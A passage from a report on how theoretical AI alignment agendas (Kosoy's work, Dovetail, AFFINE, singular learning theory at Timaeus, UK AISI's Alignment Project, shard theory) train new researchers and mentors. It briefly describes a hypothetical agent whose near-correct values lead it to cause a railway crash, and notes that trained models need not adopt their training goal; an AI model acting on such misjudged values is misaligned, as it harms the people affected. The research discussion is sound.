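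One brief note in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* does connect the theory to language models. An algorithm that works only when the truth is among its hypotheses might still learn to imitate a human mind. With enough computing power, a mind could be simple enough to be among those hypotheses, even though the whole world is not. AI might then reach roughly human ability and stall for a while. AI systems have since produced new mathematics, which counts against a general stall at human level. But developers no longer train these systems by imitation alone, so the idea may still be right about imitation.

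Time is the agenda's greatest difficulty. In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether it would do so in time, and wrote that most of the work still lay ahead. She told Petillo that she expected multiple decades before AI posed an existential risk. By 2025 she thought it more likely than not that over 15 years remained. If Resolution's shorter forecast is right, three people will not complete a theory of agents before superintelligence arrives, and thirty would not either unless AI did much of the mathematics.

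### Money for research but not for successors

The agenda has never had more than one established mentor, but Kosoy stayed with it. She was able and willing to mentor throughout this period, and she kept looking for new ways to do so after earlier plans failed.

The supply of applicants is less clear. Her entry requirements exclude most people who apply to alignment programmes, and she reported only modest interest in 2025. But MATS found people for her to teach in two winters, and at least one of them stayed. More money would probably have attracted more applicants, since a doctoral student is more likely to spend a year learning a difficult theory if it might lead to a job.

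Kosoy said she cancelled the programme for lack of money, and her unsuccessful appeal for a third salary fits that account. It is harder to tell how far the lack of money reflected the funders' judgment of the work. Several of them paid for her research, so they are unlikely to have thought it worthless, and none appears to have published a verdict against it like the one MIRI gave on its own team. But they may have doubted that the theory would be ready in time, or preferred to fund agendas they could assess themselves.

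## Dovetail and AFFINE: training theorists with few experienced mentors

Dovetail and AFFINE both tried to train theorists without a senior theorist to supervise each trainee. Kosoy had an agenda to teach but, unlike Alex Altair, had no money for a programme. Altair had funding for a fellowship in agent foundations in 2024 and was unsure whether he was skilled enough to lead it. He ran it anyway, and later named the group Dovetail. In 2026, AFFINE brought thirty people to a Czech country house for a month and had them teach one another.

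### Dovetail's first fellows

Altair had been a MIRI fellow and a MATS scholar, and had dropped out of college twice, according to Dovetail's *Contributors*. In early 2024 he led a project at AI Safety Camp, partly to learn whether he should lead other researchers. That September he advertised a paid fellowship funded by a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Under Dovetail's original call, a recruit could work as an intern, a research assistant or a postdoc, or even mentor Altair.

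Fourteen people applied. Altair interviewed four and accepted three, as he reported in Dovetail's 2025 retrospective. A fourth fellow, apparently the physicist Alfred Harwood, came straight from the camp project. The applicants impressed Altair, and he wished he had more money to give out. He rejected some because their mathematics was too weak or their interests were too far from his, and others because they were too advanced for him to help. He therefore turned away some of the people who might have been ready to mentor soonest.

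The grant was $60,000. By mid-February 2025 he had paid the four fellows about $24,000, at $25 an hour, for roughly 1,000 hours of research. They worked fewer hours than he had budgeted, so there was money to continue for several more months.

In the first three months the fellows published eight main posts. Four explained existing research, two contained small original results and two set out ideas that were not yet mathematical. Dovetail's *Our Writings* lists a result that is a variant of the Good Regulator Theorem, Conant and Ashby's 1970 claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The variant is about a regulator that is meant to make an output as predictable as possible but has imperfect information about its surroundings, like a thermostat with a faulty thermometer.

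The fellows wrote no papers in that time, because Altair did not think they had results worth one. Short projects at AI Safety Camp and PIBBSS do sometimes lead to papers, but he thought these were mostly projects with an experiment, which researchers can often write up even if it does not turn out as they hoped. Three months seemed too short to produce a paper in agent foundations. He also partly blamed his own skill, and perhaps his advice to write explanations, which took time from research. He defended that advice because writing an explanation shows newcomers where their understanding stops.

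### A mentor who doubted his ability

Altair wrote, "In 3 years of research I have not produced a result." He could not keep up with the technical work of four people, even on projects he had given them. He let the fellows follow their interests, and they ended up with four different projects. Dovetail's closing talks ranged from the building blocks of concepts to whether agent-like behaviour generalises. Because the projects differed, the fellows worked together less, and Altair understood each project less well and was less useful to them. He later thought that some fellows would have been equally happy on a shared project, and wished he had asked them to present their work to one another after a few weeks.

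Altair had some evidence that he was a good fit for leading researchers. A funder had backed him, several people had given him months of their time, and almost all of their anonymous feedback was positive. He gave this limited weight because he had seen other people repeatedly attract money and collaborators without, in his opinion, making good use of them. He still concluded that he was a reasonably good fit, and leaned slightly towards leading researchers instead of doing his own research.

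As a mentor, Altair could easily supply newcomers with projects, because he had far more problems than he could ever work on himself. Checking technical work in four subjects was much harder, and a more accomplished mathematician might have struggled with it too.

### The second cohort and its papers

In 2025 Dovetail won a grant from ARIA, which also funds Kosoy. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Dovetail's project under Harwood's name, one of 15 with budgets of up to £500,000. By then Harwood was leading the group with Altair.

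Dovetail (2025) changed the format, offering ten-week places, some of which could be extended to a full year, with two to five meetings a week and a compulsory final write-up. The advertisement also listed specific problems that fellows could work on. Applicants who passed two interviews received £200 to write a detailed proposal, which let the leaders see how each applicant would plan a project before accepting them.

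At least seven people took part, starting in late 2025. The Dovetail fellows who introduced themselves online included a physics undergraduate, a philosopher of physics and someone trained in computational neuroscience. Two of the advertised problems became papers.

The first paper extends a theorem by Richens and colleagues, who proved that a person can reconstruct a sufficiently capable agent's environment by giving the agent goals and observing its choices. Suppose someone wants to know how often a robot's wheels slip on a certain floor. They give the robot a goal it can meet in two ways: turn left first and then slip at most 30 times in 100 crossings, or turn right first and then slip more than 30 times. A capable robot chooses the turn that goes with the more likely outcome. By varying the number 30 and noting where the robot switches direction, the person can estimate how often its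 wheels slip.

The original proof assumed that the agent never acts at random and can observe everything relevant about its surroundings. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions, although the estimate is less precise if the agent acts at random. He also proved that the number of goals the agent must be good at need only grow exponentially, rather than doubly exponentially, with how far ahead it must plan. The advertisement had asked for a more plausible set of goals, so this was close to what the leaders wanted. Cifuentes had joined in November 2025 and dated the paper 4 February 2026.

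The second paper is about what happens when an AI system's values are almost right. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, imagine researchers who train an agent until its values differ from human values on at most a fraction β of the possible states of the world. If there are N states and people regard none of them as perfect, then catastrophic values can pass this test exactly when

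β ≥ 1/N

An agent with enough power can cause a disaster if it misjudges a single state. The paper's example is a railway junction with two switches, which give four settings. People rate three of the settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and rate the fourth, which causes a crash, 0. An agent that agrees about the first three but rates the crash 1.0 would cause the crash if it had enough power to shape the world. In a discussion of the result, Cross pointed out that it does not show how likely training is to produce such values.

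Winter Cross had earlier proved a smaller theorem, in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, about whether a system that behaves like an agent must be built like one. A lookup table can list the right action for any finite number of situations, but as the environment grows, the system meets situations that aren't in the table and responds to them all with the same default behavior. Cross showed that any finite-state system whose success grows faster than such a table's must contain at least two separate loops, which let it treat infinitely many situations alike. Cross said this was a long way from showing that the system is an agent.

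These results are modest, but they are more than the first cohort had after three months. The prepared problems probably helped, since fellows did not have to spend their first weeks finding a question. But other things changed at the same time, including two leaders instead of one, more fellows, and the possibility of a year's work.

### Who stayed at Dovetail

Harwood and José Pedro Faustino from the first cohort, and Cross and Léo Cymbalista from the second, coauthored the August 2026 version of the paper on values. So half of the first cohort was still doing research with Dovetail about 18 months after the cohort's first three months ended. Cifuentes commented on a draft of Harwood's explanation of condensation, Eisenstat's theory of concepts, so he also kept some contact with the subject. It is less clear what happened to the other four known members of the second cohort.

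Harwood is a full successor because he now leads research and mentors others. One successor from four fellows is 25%, far above the 7.5% in the worked example. But Harwood already had a doctorate, and one unusually good recruit can easily raise the rate in a group this small. Harwood also worked on a Dovetail project about Wentworth's theory of abstractions with Jeremy Gillen, who is now on Resolution's agent foundations team. People trained by a mentor with no results of his own can evidently end up working with the field's leading researchers.

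Funding conditions then became tighter. Dovetail (2026) advertised higher pay, equivalent to £62,400 a year instead of £36,000, but only to people living in the UK. That rule would probably have excluded Cymbalista and Faustino, who are both at the University of São Paulo. The fellowship had to end by mid-August, and Dovetail could offer extensions only if it found the money.

### A month at AFFINE

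Mateusz Bagiński, a 2024 PIBBSS fellow, designed AFFINE's seminar with several colleagues. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) set the minimum budget at $179,520, or about $6,000 for each of thirty participants, which is roughly what Altair paid each of his first fellows in wages. A private donor paid for the seminar.

The seminar ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026. According to AFFINE's call for applicants, participants would choose a topic, read and talk about it until they understood it, and then teach it to someone else, usually one to one. Two mentors would be there full time, and others, including Demski, would visit or join remotely. The organisers also built an app where participants could find reading material and mark the topics they were willing to explain. Talks and workshops filled four days a week, and participants organised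 their own sessions on two more.

The organisers wanted participants to spend the month understanding the alignment problem as a whole, including the parts nobody can yet state clearly, and did not expect new research. They thought most programmes, which need results within months, push newcomers towards questions that are easier to answer but matter less.

AFFINE's organisers argued in their retrospective that one-to-one mentoring does not scale, since "there simply are not that many truly good mentors to go around". Their main objection, though, was that newcomers who follow one mentor's guidance may never learn to set their own direction, which the organisers wanted them to do. They also believed that teaching a subject forces people to reorganise what they know about it, much as Altair believed about writing explanations.

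How serious the objection about scale is depends on the length of the programme. If the two full-time mentors split thirty people between them and gave each person an hour a week, each mentor would spend fifteen hours a week on this. They could manage that for a month, but could hardly keep it up for years alongside their own research.

The objection about independence is harder to assess. Altair gave his first fellows a great deal of freedom, and came to think that this had deprived them of some collaboration and useful help. AFFINE's participants also needed direction. Nobody was going to judge them on output, but they did not believe this and kept trying to produce it. A participant who commented on AFFINE's retrospective recalled that halfway through the month the organisers called everyone together and told them to stop. The participant admired this, and thought it had been possible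 only because some of the organisers understood the problem deeply.

### Why people would still need to frame problems

AFFINE's organisers expected AI to improve fastest at problems whose answers are easy to check, such as coding and technical mathematics, and they quoted Demski on how much more he could do with a recent Claude model. They expected slower progress at deciding what the problem is, and thought it very hard for people to evaluate intellectual work they could not have done themselves. They concluded that research would come to depend on people who can find the right questions and state them clearly.

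The organisers offered no test of this forecast. If they are right, some of the skills Dovetail's fellows practised will soon be less valuable. For example, Cifuentes weakened the assumptions of a known theorem, which is the kind of well-specified task they expect AI to take over. But newcomers may still need to practise such tasks before they can ask good questions.

Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research himself, commented on the proposal that he doubted the seminar would teach people to find good questions. He predicted that participants would mostly study existing work. In his experience, newcomers use study as an escape, because even when linear algebra is hard the next step is always clear, while in alignment it often isn't. Bagiński replied that people first need to know what others have tried and why it failed. He also intended to teach research skills, mainly in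 the year after the seminar, but did not expect most people to acquire them. Mayer later appeared on AFFINE's list of mentors.

### What participants' ratings can show

About a month after the seminar, participants gave it an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it, 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem, 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity and 8.1 for its effect on their mental state. They were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people they had met there. The organisers were pleased with these numbers but wrote that the numbers don't matter, and that they could not measure how freely participants had learned to think.

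The ratings are good evidence that people enjoyed the month and stayed friends afterward, but much weaker evidence that they understood the problem, since someone who confidently misunderstood it might also give a high score.

The ratings cannot show that AFFINE trained successors, because no newcomer could have become one within two months. Some participants planned to work in governance or public communication instead of research. The averages also don't distinguish the few people who matter most for succession. At the worked example's rates, thirty participants would produce about two mentors, with a 10% chance of none, and the ratings could be equally high in either case. To find out whether it had trained successors, AFFINE would have to count how many participants were leading research and teaching others several years later.

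### How long it takes to train a theorist

Altair found, both at AI Safety Camp and with his first fellows, that newcomers needed most of three months to get up to speed. By 2025 Dovetail estimated about six weeks. The amount of work may be much the same, because the first fellows averaged only 250 hours each, or about six weeks full-time. Even then, they had learned only enough to see how the main ideas relate to the open problems.

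Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment at MIRI for about seven years, thought that learning to approach the core problem probably takes multiple years, with little feedback. He advised donors to fund AFFINE's year-long fellowship as well as its month-long seminar, since much of what people learned in the seminar might otherwise be wasted.

| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing how the main ideas relate to open problems | About six weeks | Dovetail's estimate |
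| Proving a modest new theorem | About three months | Cifuentes |
| Helping to lead a research group | About 20 months | Harwood, from AI Safety Camp to the 2025 fellowship |
| Learning to approach the core problems | Several years | Benson-Tilsen's opinion |

The middle two figures each come from one person who did well, so a typical newcomer would probably take longer. Harwood's 20 months are within the 12 to 24 Kidd recommended, but he had already learned how to do research during his doctorate.

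### What newcomers can teach one another

Newcomers can explain existing ideas to one another well. Someone who first understood a theorem last week may remember better than an expert what was confusing about it. Dovetail's first fellows began reading papers and a textbook together without Altair asking them to, and he found such group reading very helpful. If people learn the basics this way, the few experienced mentors can spend their time on questions that only they can answer.

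Newcomers are much less able to tell one another which problem is worth a year of work, or when a correct proof shows nothing important. They also can't easily check one another's work if each has a different project, as Altair's first fellows did. Their weekly meetings were mostly brief updates, too short for anyone to follow what the others were doing.

Mentors can put some of this judgment in writing. For the 2026 round, Dovetail's leaders wrote one-page descriptions of possible projects, which any number of applicants could read. But applicants reading a page have no one to notice when they misunderstand the problem, and the descriptions can be no better than their writers' judgment. Dovetail told applicants that "no one is an expert in agent foundations". If so, the gap between a mentor like Altair and the most senior people is smaller than it looks, but there is also less reliable judgment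 to pass on.

### Where each programme ran short

| Question | Dovetail | AFFINE |
|---|---|---|
| Was anyone able and willing to mentor? | Altair was willing but doubted his ability, and Harwood later joined him | Two people full time, with many others for shorter periods |
| Were there suitable applicants? | Yes, including some too advanced for Altair to help | Yes, enough to add an online programme |
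| Was there money? | Yes for short fellowships, less certainly for longer ones | Yes for the month, but not for the following year as of February 2026 |
| Did funders judge the work's prospects? | Two funders paid for it | A private donor paid for the seminar |

A shortage of applicants was not the main limit on either programme. AFFINE extended its deadline by two weeks, but so many people then applied that Bagiński and Roberts, in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*, invited others to take part remotely. Dovetail had only fourteen applicants, but Altair still thought there were more good people than he could pay.

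No funder seems to have publicly judged either programme's work unpromising. Most researchers who commented on AFFINE's proposal supported it, but this is weak evidence of merit. The organisers had posted the proposal partly to collect opinions for a possible donor, several commenters knew the organisers, and at least six later became mentors at the seminar.

Dovetail and AFFINE both had limited mentoring, but each found a way to start training newcomers. Both then had trouble paying for the longer period in which a newcomer might become a mentor. AFFINE's full plan, which included about ten fellows for a year, would have cost $1.6 million. Its organisers valued the seminar alone at 44% of the full plan, and the seminar with a very cheap fellowship for a few people at 70%. That fellowship would have added only about $60,000 to the seminar's cost, and one organiser later admitted that the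 70% estimate was optimistic about what so little money could achieve.

After the seminar, AFFINE's organisers scheduled a second one for January 2027 and still hoped to start a longer fellowship. They were talking to PIBBSS about working together, and planned to study MIRI's workshops and Wentworth's MATS stream for ideas. They asked donors for two months' wages at the minimum wage to pay for the preparation.

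## Singular learning theory: mentors brought in from universities

Dovetail and AFFINE began with newcomers and hoped that some would become mentors, but singular learning theory already had a mentor when it entered alignment research. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, was teaching the subject to a few students before he saw any use for it in alignment. Timaeus, the nonprofit built around his agenda, grew from four people when it opened in October 2023 to about twenty by April 2026.

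### Why counting parameters can mislead

Statisticians often judge a model's complexity by counting its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two parameters, a and b. Setting a = 2 and b = 3 gives the same predictions as a = 1 and b = 6, because the predictions depend only on the product. The model can therefore learn only one number, so counting two parameters overstates its complexity.

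The learning coefficient, λ, corrects the count by measuring how fast the good settings run out as the standard gets stricter. Let ε be the largest acceptable loss (the measure of error that training reduces) above the minimum. Apart from a logarithmic factor that sometimes appears,

volume of acceptable settings ∝ ε^λ

If two parameters each have one correct value, the acceptable settings typically form a disc or ellipse whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. In the a × b model, if the correct product is 6, the acceptable settings form a thin strip along the curve ab = 6. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. Dividing ε by 100 therefore divides the disc's area by 100 but the strip's area by only 10.

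When every parameter matters, λ is half the number of parameters. In episode 31 of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2024), Murfet gave the example of a model with ten parameters. A solution that fixes all ten has λ = 5, while one that leaves two free has λ = 4.

Neural networks have a great deal of this freedom. In many of them, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the network's output. Murfet finds such symmetries boring, because every setting of the network has them. He is interested in how different solutions to the same task leave different amounts of freedom, so that one network can hold simpler and more complex solutions.

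A Bayesian learner that assigns probabilities to these settings has to trade accuracy against simplicity. Sumio Watanabe, who founded the theory, proved that with enough data it favours the solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × ln n

where n is the number of examples seen. Suppose that Murfet's simpler solution has a loss 0.01 higher than the other (an illustrative figure).

| Examples seen | Cost of the simpler solution's extra loss | Cost of the other's extra complexity | Favoured solution |
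|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.6 | Simpler |
| 500 | 5.0 | 6.2 | Simpler |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 6.9 | More accurate |

The learner switches at about 650 examples. The theory therefore predicts that learning can jump from one kind of solution to another. These jumps are called phase transitions.

This matters for alignment because two networks can do equally well on their training data but work out their answers differently, and so can behave differently in new situations. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) conclude that standard tests are not enough to show that a widely used system is safe.

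However, the formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner, while companies train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a single setting of the weights towards lower loss. Murfet acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had rigorously justified applying the predictions to gradient descent, and that terms the formula leaves out could hide the jumps even in small systems. Researchers had to test by experiment whether the predictions held for networks trained this way.

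### How the theory reached alignment

Watanabe had worked on the theory for about 25 years by 2023, according to *Machine learning, singularity theory and phase transitions*, the page for a workshop in Amsterdam. Statisticians used one of his tools for comparing models, but few people outside his circle of students and collaborators, mostly in Japan, studied the theory itself.

Murfet learned singular learning theory from Watanabe's *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, after decades of work on algebraic geometry and related subjects. At first he thought geometry could not possibly be so useful in statistics, and he put the book away. He later returned to it and worked through it in Melbourne with a few students. So people can become mentors by studying written work, although few newcomers know as much relevant mathematics as he did.

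Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, then a doctoral student, emailed Murfet to ask what the theory could contribute to alignment. Murfet ignored the first email. When Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, Murfet replied that he didn't think the theory was useful for that. As a mathematician, he could follow Kosoy's and Garrabrant's work, but it seemed far from statistics.

Murfet changed his mind after reading more about alignment and talking to people, especially Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a former master's student who cared about the problem. He had also begun to doubt the point of his other research. He told Filan that he did mathematics to add a small brick to human knowledge, perhaps decades before anyone else would have. That seemed less worthwhile if machines would soon do the same work for five cents of electricity.

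By mid-2023 he had outlined a way to study how structure forms in a network during training, much as biologists study how an embryo develops. That June, *Singularities against the Singularity* invited alignment researchers and specialists in the theory to a two-week meeting in Berkeley. Jesse Hoogland, who helped organise it, was then a research assistant in a Cambridge laboratory (*Jesse Hoogland on Developmental Interpretability*). The speakers included Shaowei Lin, one of the few people outside Japan with a doctorate in the subject. Lin (2023) announced in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* that the first week's tutorials would be live-streamed.

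A four-day workshop in Amsterdam followed in September. In November, a week-long conference in Oxford drew academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan. The organisers set aside two more days for senior researchers and introduced them to long-term open problems.

### Timaeus grows and merges

Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and Stan van Wingerden launched Timaeus in October 2023 with a $142,000 grant led mainly by Hubinger, Kidd and two other donors. Hubinger, the former MIRI intern, had mentored Hoogland at MATS. The founders thought AI safety was short of senior researchers and mentors. They expected young people in the field to grow into those roles eventually, but thought the problem was too urgent to wait, so they planned to spend part of their time bringing in established scientists.

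| Date | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 4 | About $145,000 |
| February 2024 | 6 | Enough to last until October |
| February 2025 | 8, soon up to 12 | About $2.5 million for the year |
| April 2026 | About 20 | Coefficient Giving, the UK's AI Security Institute and others |
| August 2026 | Approaching 30, including Resolution's other staff | Resolution's $160 million grant |

Recruiting academics did not solve the shortage quickly. Four months after its launch, Timaeus still lacked senior researchers who could set directions and lead projects (Timaeus, 2024). It also paid well below the usual rates in AI safety and expected to lose excellent researchers if that continued.

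Murfet kept his university post until early 2025, when he left to become Timaeus's director of research (MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*), giving up tenure. He, Hoogland and van Wingerden helped found Resolution in June 2026, and it had merged with Timaeus by August, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Timaeus had about twenty people in April, so its staff probably make up much of the merged organization.

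### Who trained whom

Murfet trained several people through ordinary university degrees. The page *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)* describes a master's thesis that Liam Carroll finished under him in October 2021, well before Timaeus existed. Carroll later led one of the main experiments on the theory. Farrugia-Roberts is another coauthor of *You Are What You Eat*. Gerraty is a doctoral student at Melbourne who combines the theory with methods from quantum physics.

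Waring left the subject after writing a master's thesis at Melbourne that applied the theory to computer programs, and is now a doctoral student in Rome with interests in logic, computation and geometry. Former students who leave a subject are harder to trace than those who stay, so these four people do not give a reliable estimate of how many students stay.

Hoogland is the clearest successor. He came from physics, learned to do alignment research at MATS, and then worked very closely with Murfet. He told Filan (2024) in *38.2*, another AXRP episode, that Murfet had put forward the agenda. He now leads several projects and mentors MATS fellows alongside Murfet. George Wang and Zach Furman joined Timaeus as research assistants and have since been lead authors of papers, but leading a paper does not require mentoring anyone. According to Timaeus's 2026 job advertisement, scientists may report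 to unnamed research leads instead of Murfet. The agenda therefore has at least one successor who leads research and teaches, and probably a few more.

People who were already trained mattered at least as much. Susan Wei was a statistician at Melbourne and Simon Pepin Lehalleur a postdoctoral mathematician in Amsterdam when they began to collaborate with Timaeus. In the branching model, outsiders like these two and Murfet can sustain an agenda whose own mentors do not fully replace themselves.

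### Why this agenda grew

The mathematics gave newcomers something definite to learn. Watanabe had settled the main definitions and proved the central theorems, whereas researchers in agent foundations still disagree about which objects to study. A university could also award a master's degree for work on the theory without taking a view on alignment. But good mathematics was not enough on its own, since Watanabe's theory had existed for two decades without spreading far.

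Newcomers could also start with experiments. To estimate a trained network's learning coefficient, researchers move its parameters randomly around their final values and measure how much the loss rises. The loss rises less if the parameters can move in many directions without affecting it. Timaeus published software and introductory notebooks for this, and applicants to its MATS stream are asked for a strong technical background but no deep knowledge of the theory. A fellow can run useful experiments while still learning the mathematics, whereas Kosoy's students had much less they could work on before mastering the mathematics of her agenda.

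The experiments also gave outsiders results to judge. In 2024 Hoogland and colleagues found that a language model with three million parameters learned in distinct stages, most of which researchers could not have identified from its loss alone. Carroll and colleagues trained networks on varying numbers of statistical problems. Networks trained on few problems memorised them, while those trained on many learned a general method. Networks trained on an intermediate number first learned the general method, then abandoned it for memorisation, which is more complex but more accurate on the training problems. The researchers explained this by the trade-off between loss and complexity in the formula above.

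Timaeus (2025) reported that its methods now worked on models with billions of parameters, often with only a few hundred random samples. A leading machine learning conference had highlighted one of its papers. Reviewers there could assess the work without having an opinion on superintelligence, and funders who could not follow the geometry could see that specialists took it seriously.

Some results did not support the original idea. Timaeus had said the strongest criticism it knew was that phase transitions might be rare, since nobody had shown how common they were. By February 2024 it had found stages that were not necessarily fast, and began to call them "developmental stages" instead of phase transitions. The change was reasonable, but slow stages are a less striking prediction than sudden jumps. In May 2024 Murfet said it was still unclear whether the theory's phases mattered in very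 large models.

Funding explains the agenda's later growth better than its start. Murfet had students and an agenda before Timaeus had a grant, and two early papers were mostly or entirely finished before Timaeus opened. His university paid him for more than a year after the opening, so alignment donors did not have to cover his salary while they waited for results, whereas they did for Kosoy and Demski. Once results arrived, larger grants paid for jobs that let trainees stay.

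It is harder to say whether the idea was better than its rivals. Funders evidently thought it promising, and its connection to real networks made it easier to defend when they expected powerful AI soon. In February 2025, Timaeus hoped to show concrete safety improvements on leading companies' models within 6 to 12 months, but in June 2026 Resolution wrote that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at that scale. The agenda has attracted people and produced good science, but its researchers have not shown that it makes advanced AI safer.

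### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tried to attract established researchers from many subjects at once. Its Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. Researchers from 466 institutions in 42 countries sent more than 800 applications. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, as it announced in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. New partners, including OpenAI with £5.6 million, brought the total funding to £27 million.

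UK AISI did not say in that announcement how much of the money went to theory. It named mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the funded fields, and described three projects, picked to show the range of work rather than how the money was split. In one, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues apply the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. In another, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford combine theory with experiments to test a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. In the third, the nonprofit LawZero is building a system to judge how reliable information is.

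Applicants could propose work on singular learning theory, among other subjects. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, one of the project's research agendas, calls for research on whether learning coefficients can predict when a model's honesty or abilities will change, and for versions of some of Kosoy's ideas that could run on real hardware. A professor could therefore find an alignment problem there without first finding an alignment mentor. The listing is only weak independent support for the theory, because UK AISI was already working with Timaeus by early 2025.

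Grants like these pay for projects, and the professors who receive them may return to their old subjects afterwards. But if even one project in ten led an academic to keep supervising students in alignment, the field would gain six mentors, as many as MATS had in its whole agency track in winter 2024–25.

### "Reverse MATS"

In *What's next for the field of agent foundations* (2023), MacDermott proposed sending junior alignment researchers to work for senior academics. He reasoned that academics whose expertise might help often do not know that alignment is connected to their work, and will not attend a training programme to find out. He suggested approaching them one by one, starting with people in obviously related fields or with some existing interest. He gave Murfet as a likely example, and thought that persuading anyone else would be much harder.

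The junior partner would contribute knowledge of the alignment literature. A busy professor new to the field might not realise, for example, that a trained model need not adopt the goal its training rewards, and could build a research programme on that mistake. A junior partner who had read widely would notice it.

Ammann doubted that junior assistants should be the main part of the plan. She put more weight on workshops, conferences and networks where senior people could come to understand the problems. Gietelink Oldenziel thought that academics respond to ideas, not money, and must believe a problem is solvable, interesting and suited to their methods. One reader objected that the discussion was all about programmes, with little on the technical problems that any attempt to build a field depends on.

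Murfet's case fits much of this. A doctoral student approached him individually, a former student supplied knowledge of alignment, and the problem suited his expertise in geometry. The workshops that followed were closer to Ammann's version. No programme placed an assistant with him, though, and the junior people later founded their own organisation. He was also unusually easy to recruit, since he had already read about the control of machines and moved towards deep learning.

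The case is also not independent evidence for the proposal, because Murfet's example helped to inspire it. Gietelink Oldenziel had recruited Murfet before discussing the idea with MacDermott. The dialogue gives no count of the academics whom people tried and failed to recruit.

The Alignment Project's 800 applications suggest that money attracts academics more than Gietelink Oldenziel allowed, at least once a funder describes problems that suit their methods. Applying for a grant is a much smaller commitment than giving up tenure, though.

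### Keeping university mentors

Murfet was able to mentor from the start and became willing in 2023. A commenter who was evidently Murfet wrote under Timaeus's launch announcement that he had "plenty of experience supervising MSc and PhD students", but asked for advice on building an institution. Suitable newcomers were also available, and Timaeus hired several research assistants in its first months. Money was short until late 2024, but the work continued. Several donors had judged the agenda worth supporting by October 2023, before most of the experiments had been done. One of them was Kidd, who defers to experts on basic research, so the donors' confidence may have rested partly on Murfet's standing as a mathematician.

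Senior people remained scarce even after the money arrived. In April 2026, Timaeus (2026) was still open to hiring research leads who had trained junior researchers to work independently. By then it could also use experienced supervisors to check the work of AI assistants, which did much of its calculation and coding. It compared this checking to supervising graduate students.

When Murfet left Melbourne, the agenda also lost a source of long-term mentorship. A tenured professor can take doctoral students for decades with university funding, while a mentor at a nonprofit depends on grants. Resolution also does not currently plan to recruit people who need substantial mentorship. Murfet and Hoogland can still teach through MATS, where fellows meet with both of them weekly and with at least one of them individually every other week, but a fellowship is much shorter than a doctorate. Timaeus's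 new fellowship for tenured faculty would avoid this loss, because the fellows keep their university posts while they work on the agenda.

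## Shard theory: an active mentor whose subject changed

Unlike singular learning theory, which grew after an established mathematician took it up, shard theory faded while one of its two founders, Alex Turner, was training new researchers. Turner has mentored at MATS since the winter of 2022–23 and calls his group there Team Shard, but its members have mostly worked on other subjects.

### What Turner and Pope proposed

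Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory in 2022. By that autumn Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI and Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University. They objected to asking what single goal an advanced AI system will have, because people do not seem to have one. To predict how someone will behave when visiting their mother, it helps to know how the last visit went and whether they are shy or tired. It helps much less to work out which actions would best serve a fixed goal in life.

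A shard is a part of a brain or an artificial network that influences decisions only in some situations. *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?* (Rishika, 2024) retells Turner and Pope's main example, a baby who likes juice. Tasting juice strengthens whatever mental steps led to it. At first these may only be grabbing a pouch within reach, but later they include moving around to find one and remembering where it might be. The baby develops a juice shard, which becomes active when juice seems available and "bids" for plans that lead to it. Other shards bid for other plans, and the baby's behaviour depends on all of them.

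Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory: An Overview*, described the theory's aim as explaining how an agent's training rewards relate to the values it learns. Turner and Pope argued that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, so an agent trained with rewards need not end up wanting reward. They expected a shard to be most active in situations like those where it formed, which would explain why people care more about someone they can see. They also argued that genes cannot specify where in the brain the concept of death will form, so genes cannot directly make people fear death, and people must learn most of their values from simpler signals.

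The theory gave Turner some hope about alignment, because an AI system with an imperfect mixture of shards might still treat people well if the shards concerned with human welfare were strong enough. That hope is in tension with Dovetail's later result that an agent with enough power can cause a disaster by misjudging a single state.

### Cheese in a maze

Turner and his first MATS fellows tested the theory on a network that other researchers had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

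The team expected to find several goals, each active in different situations. They recorded predictions as they worked, and in March 2023 they invited others to predict the results before seeing them. One question was whether the network had a single objective, several context-dependent goals or something stranger.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, first looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, while a statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the walking distance was the same. The network received a picture of the whole maze, so it could have ignored straight-line distance. The researchers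 concluded that nearby cheese activates the goal of reaching it, much as seeing a friend might activate concern for them.

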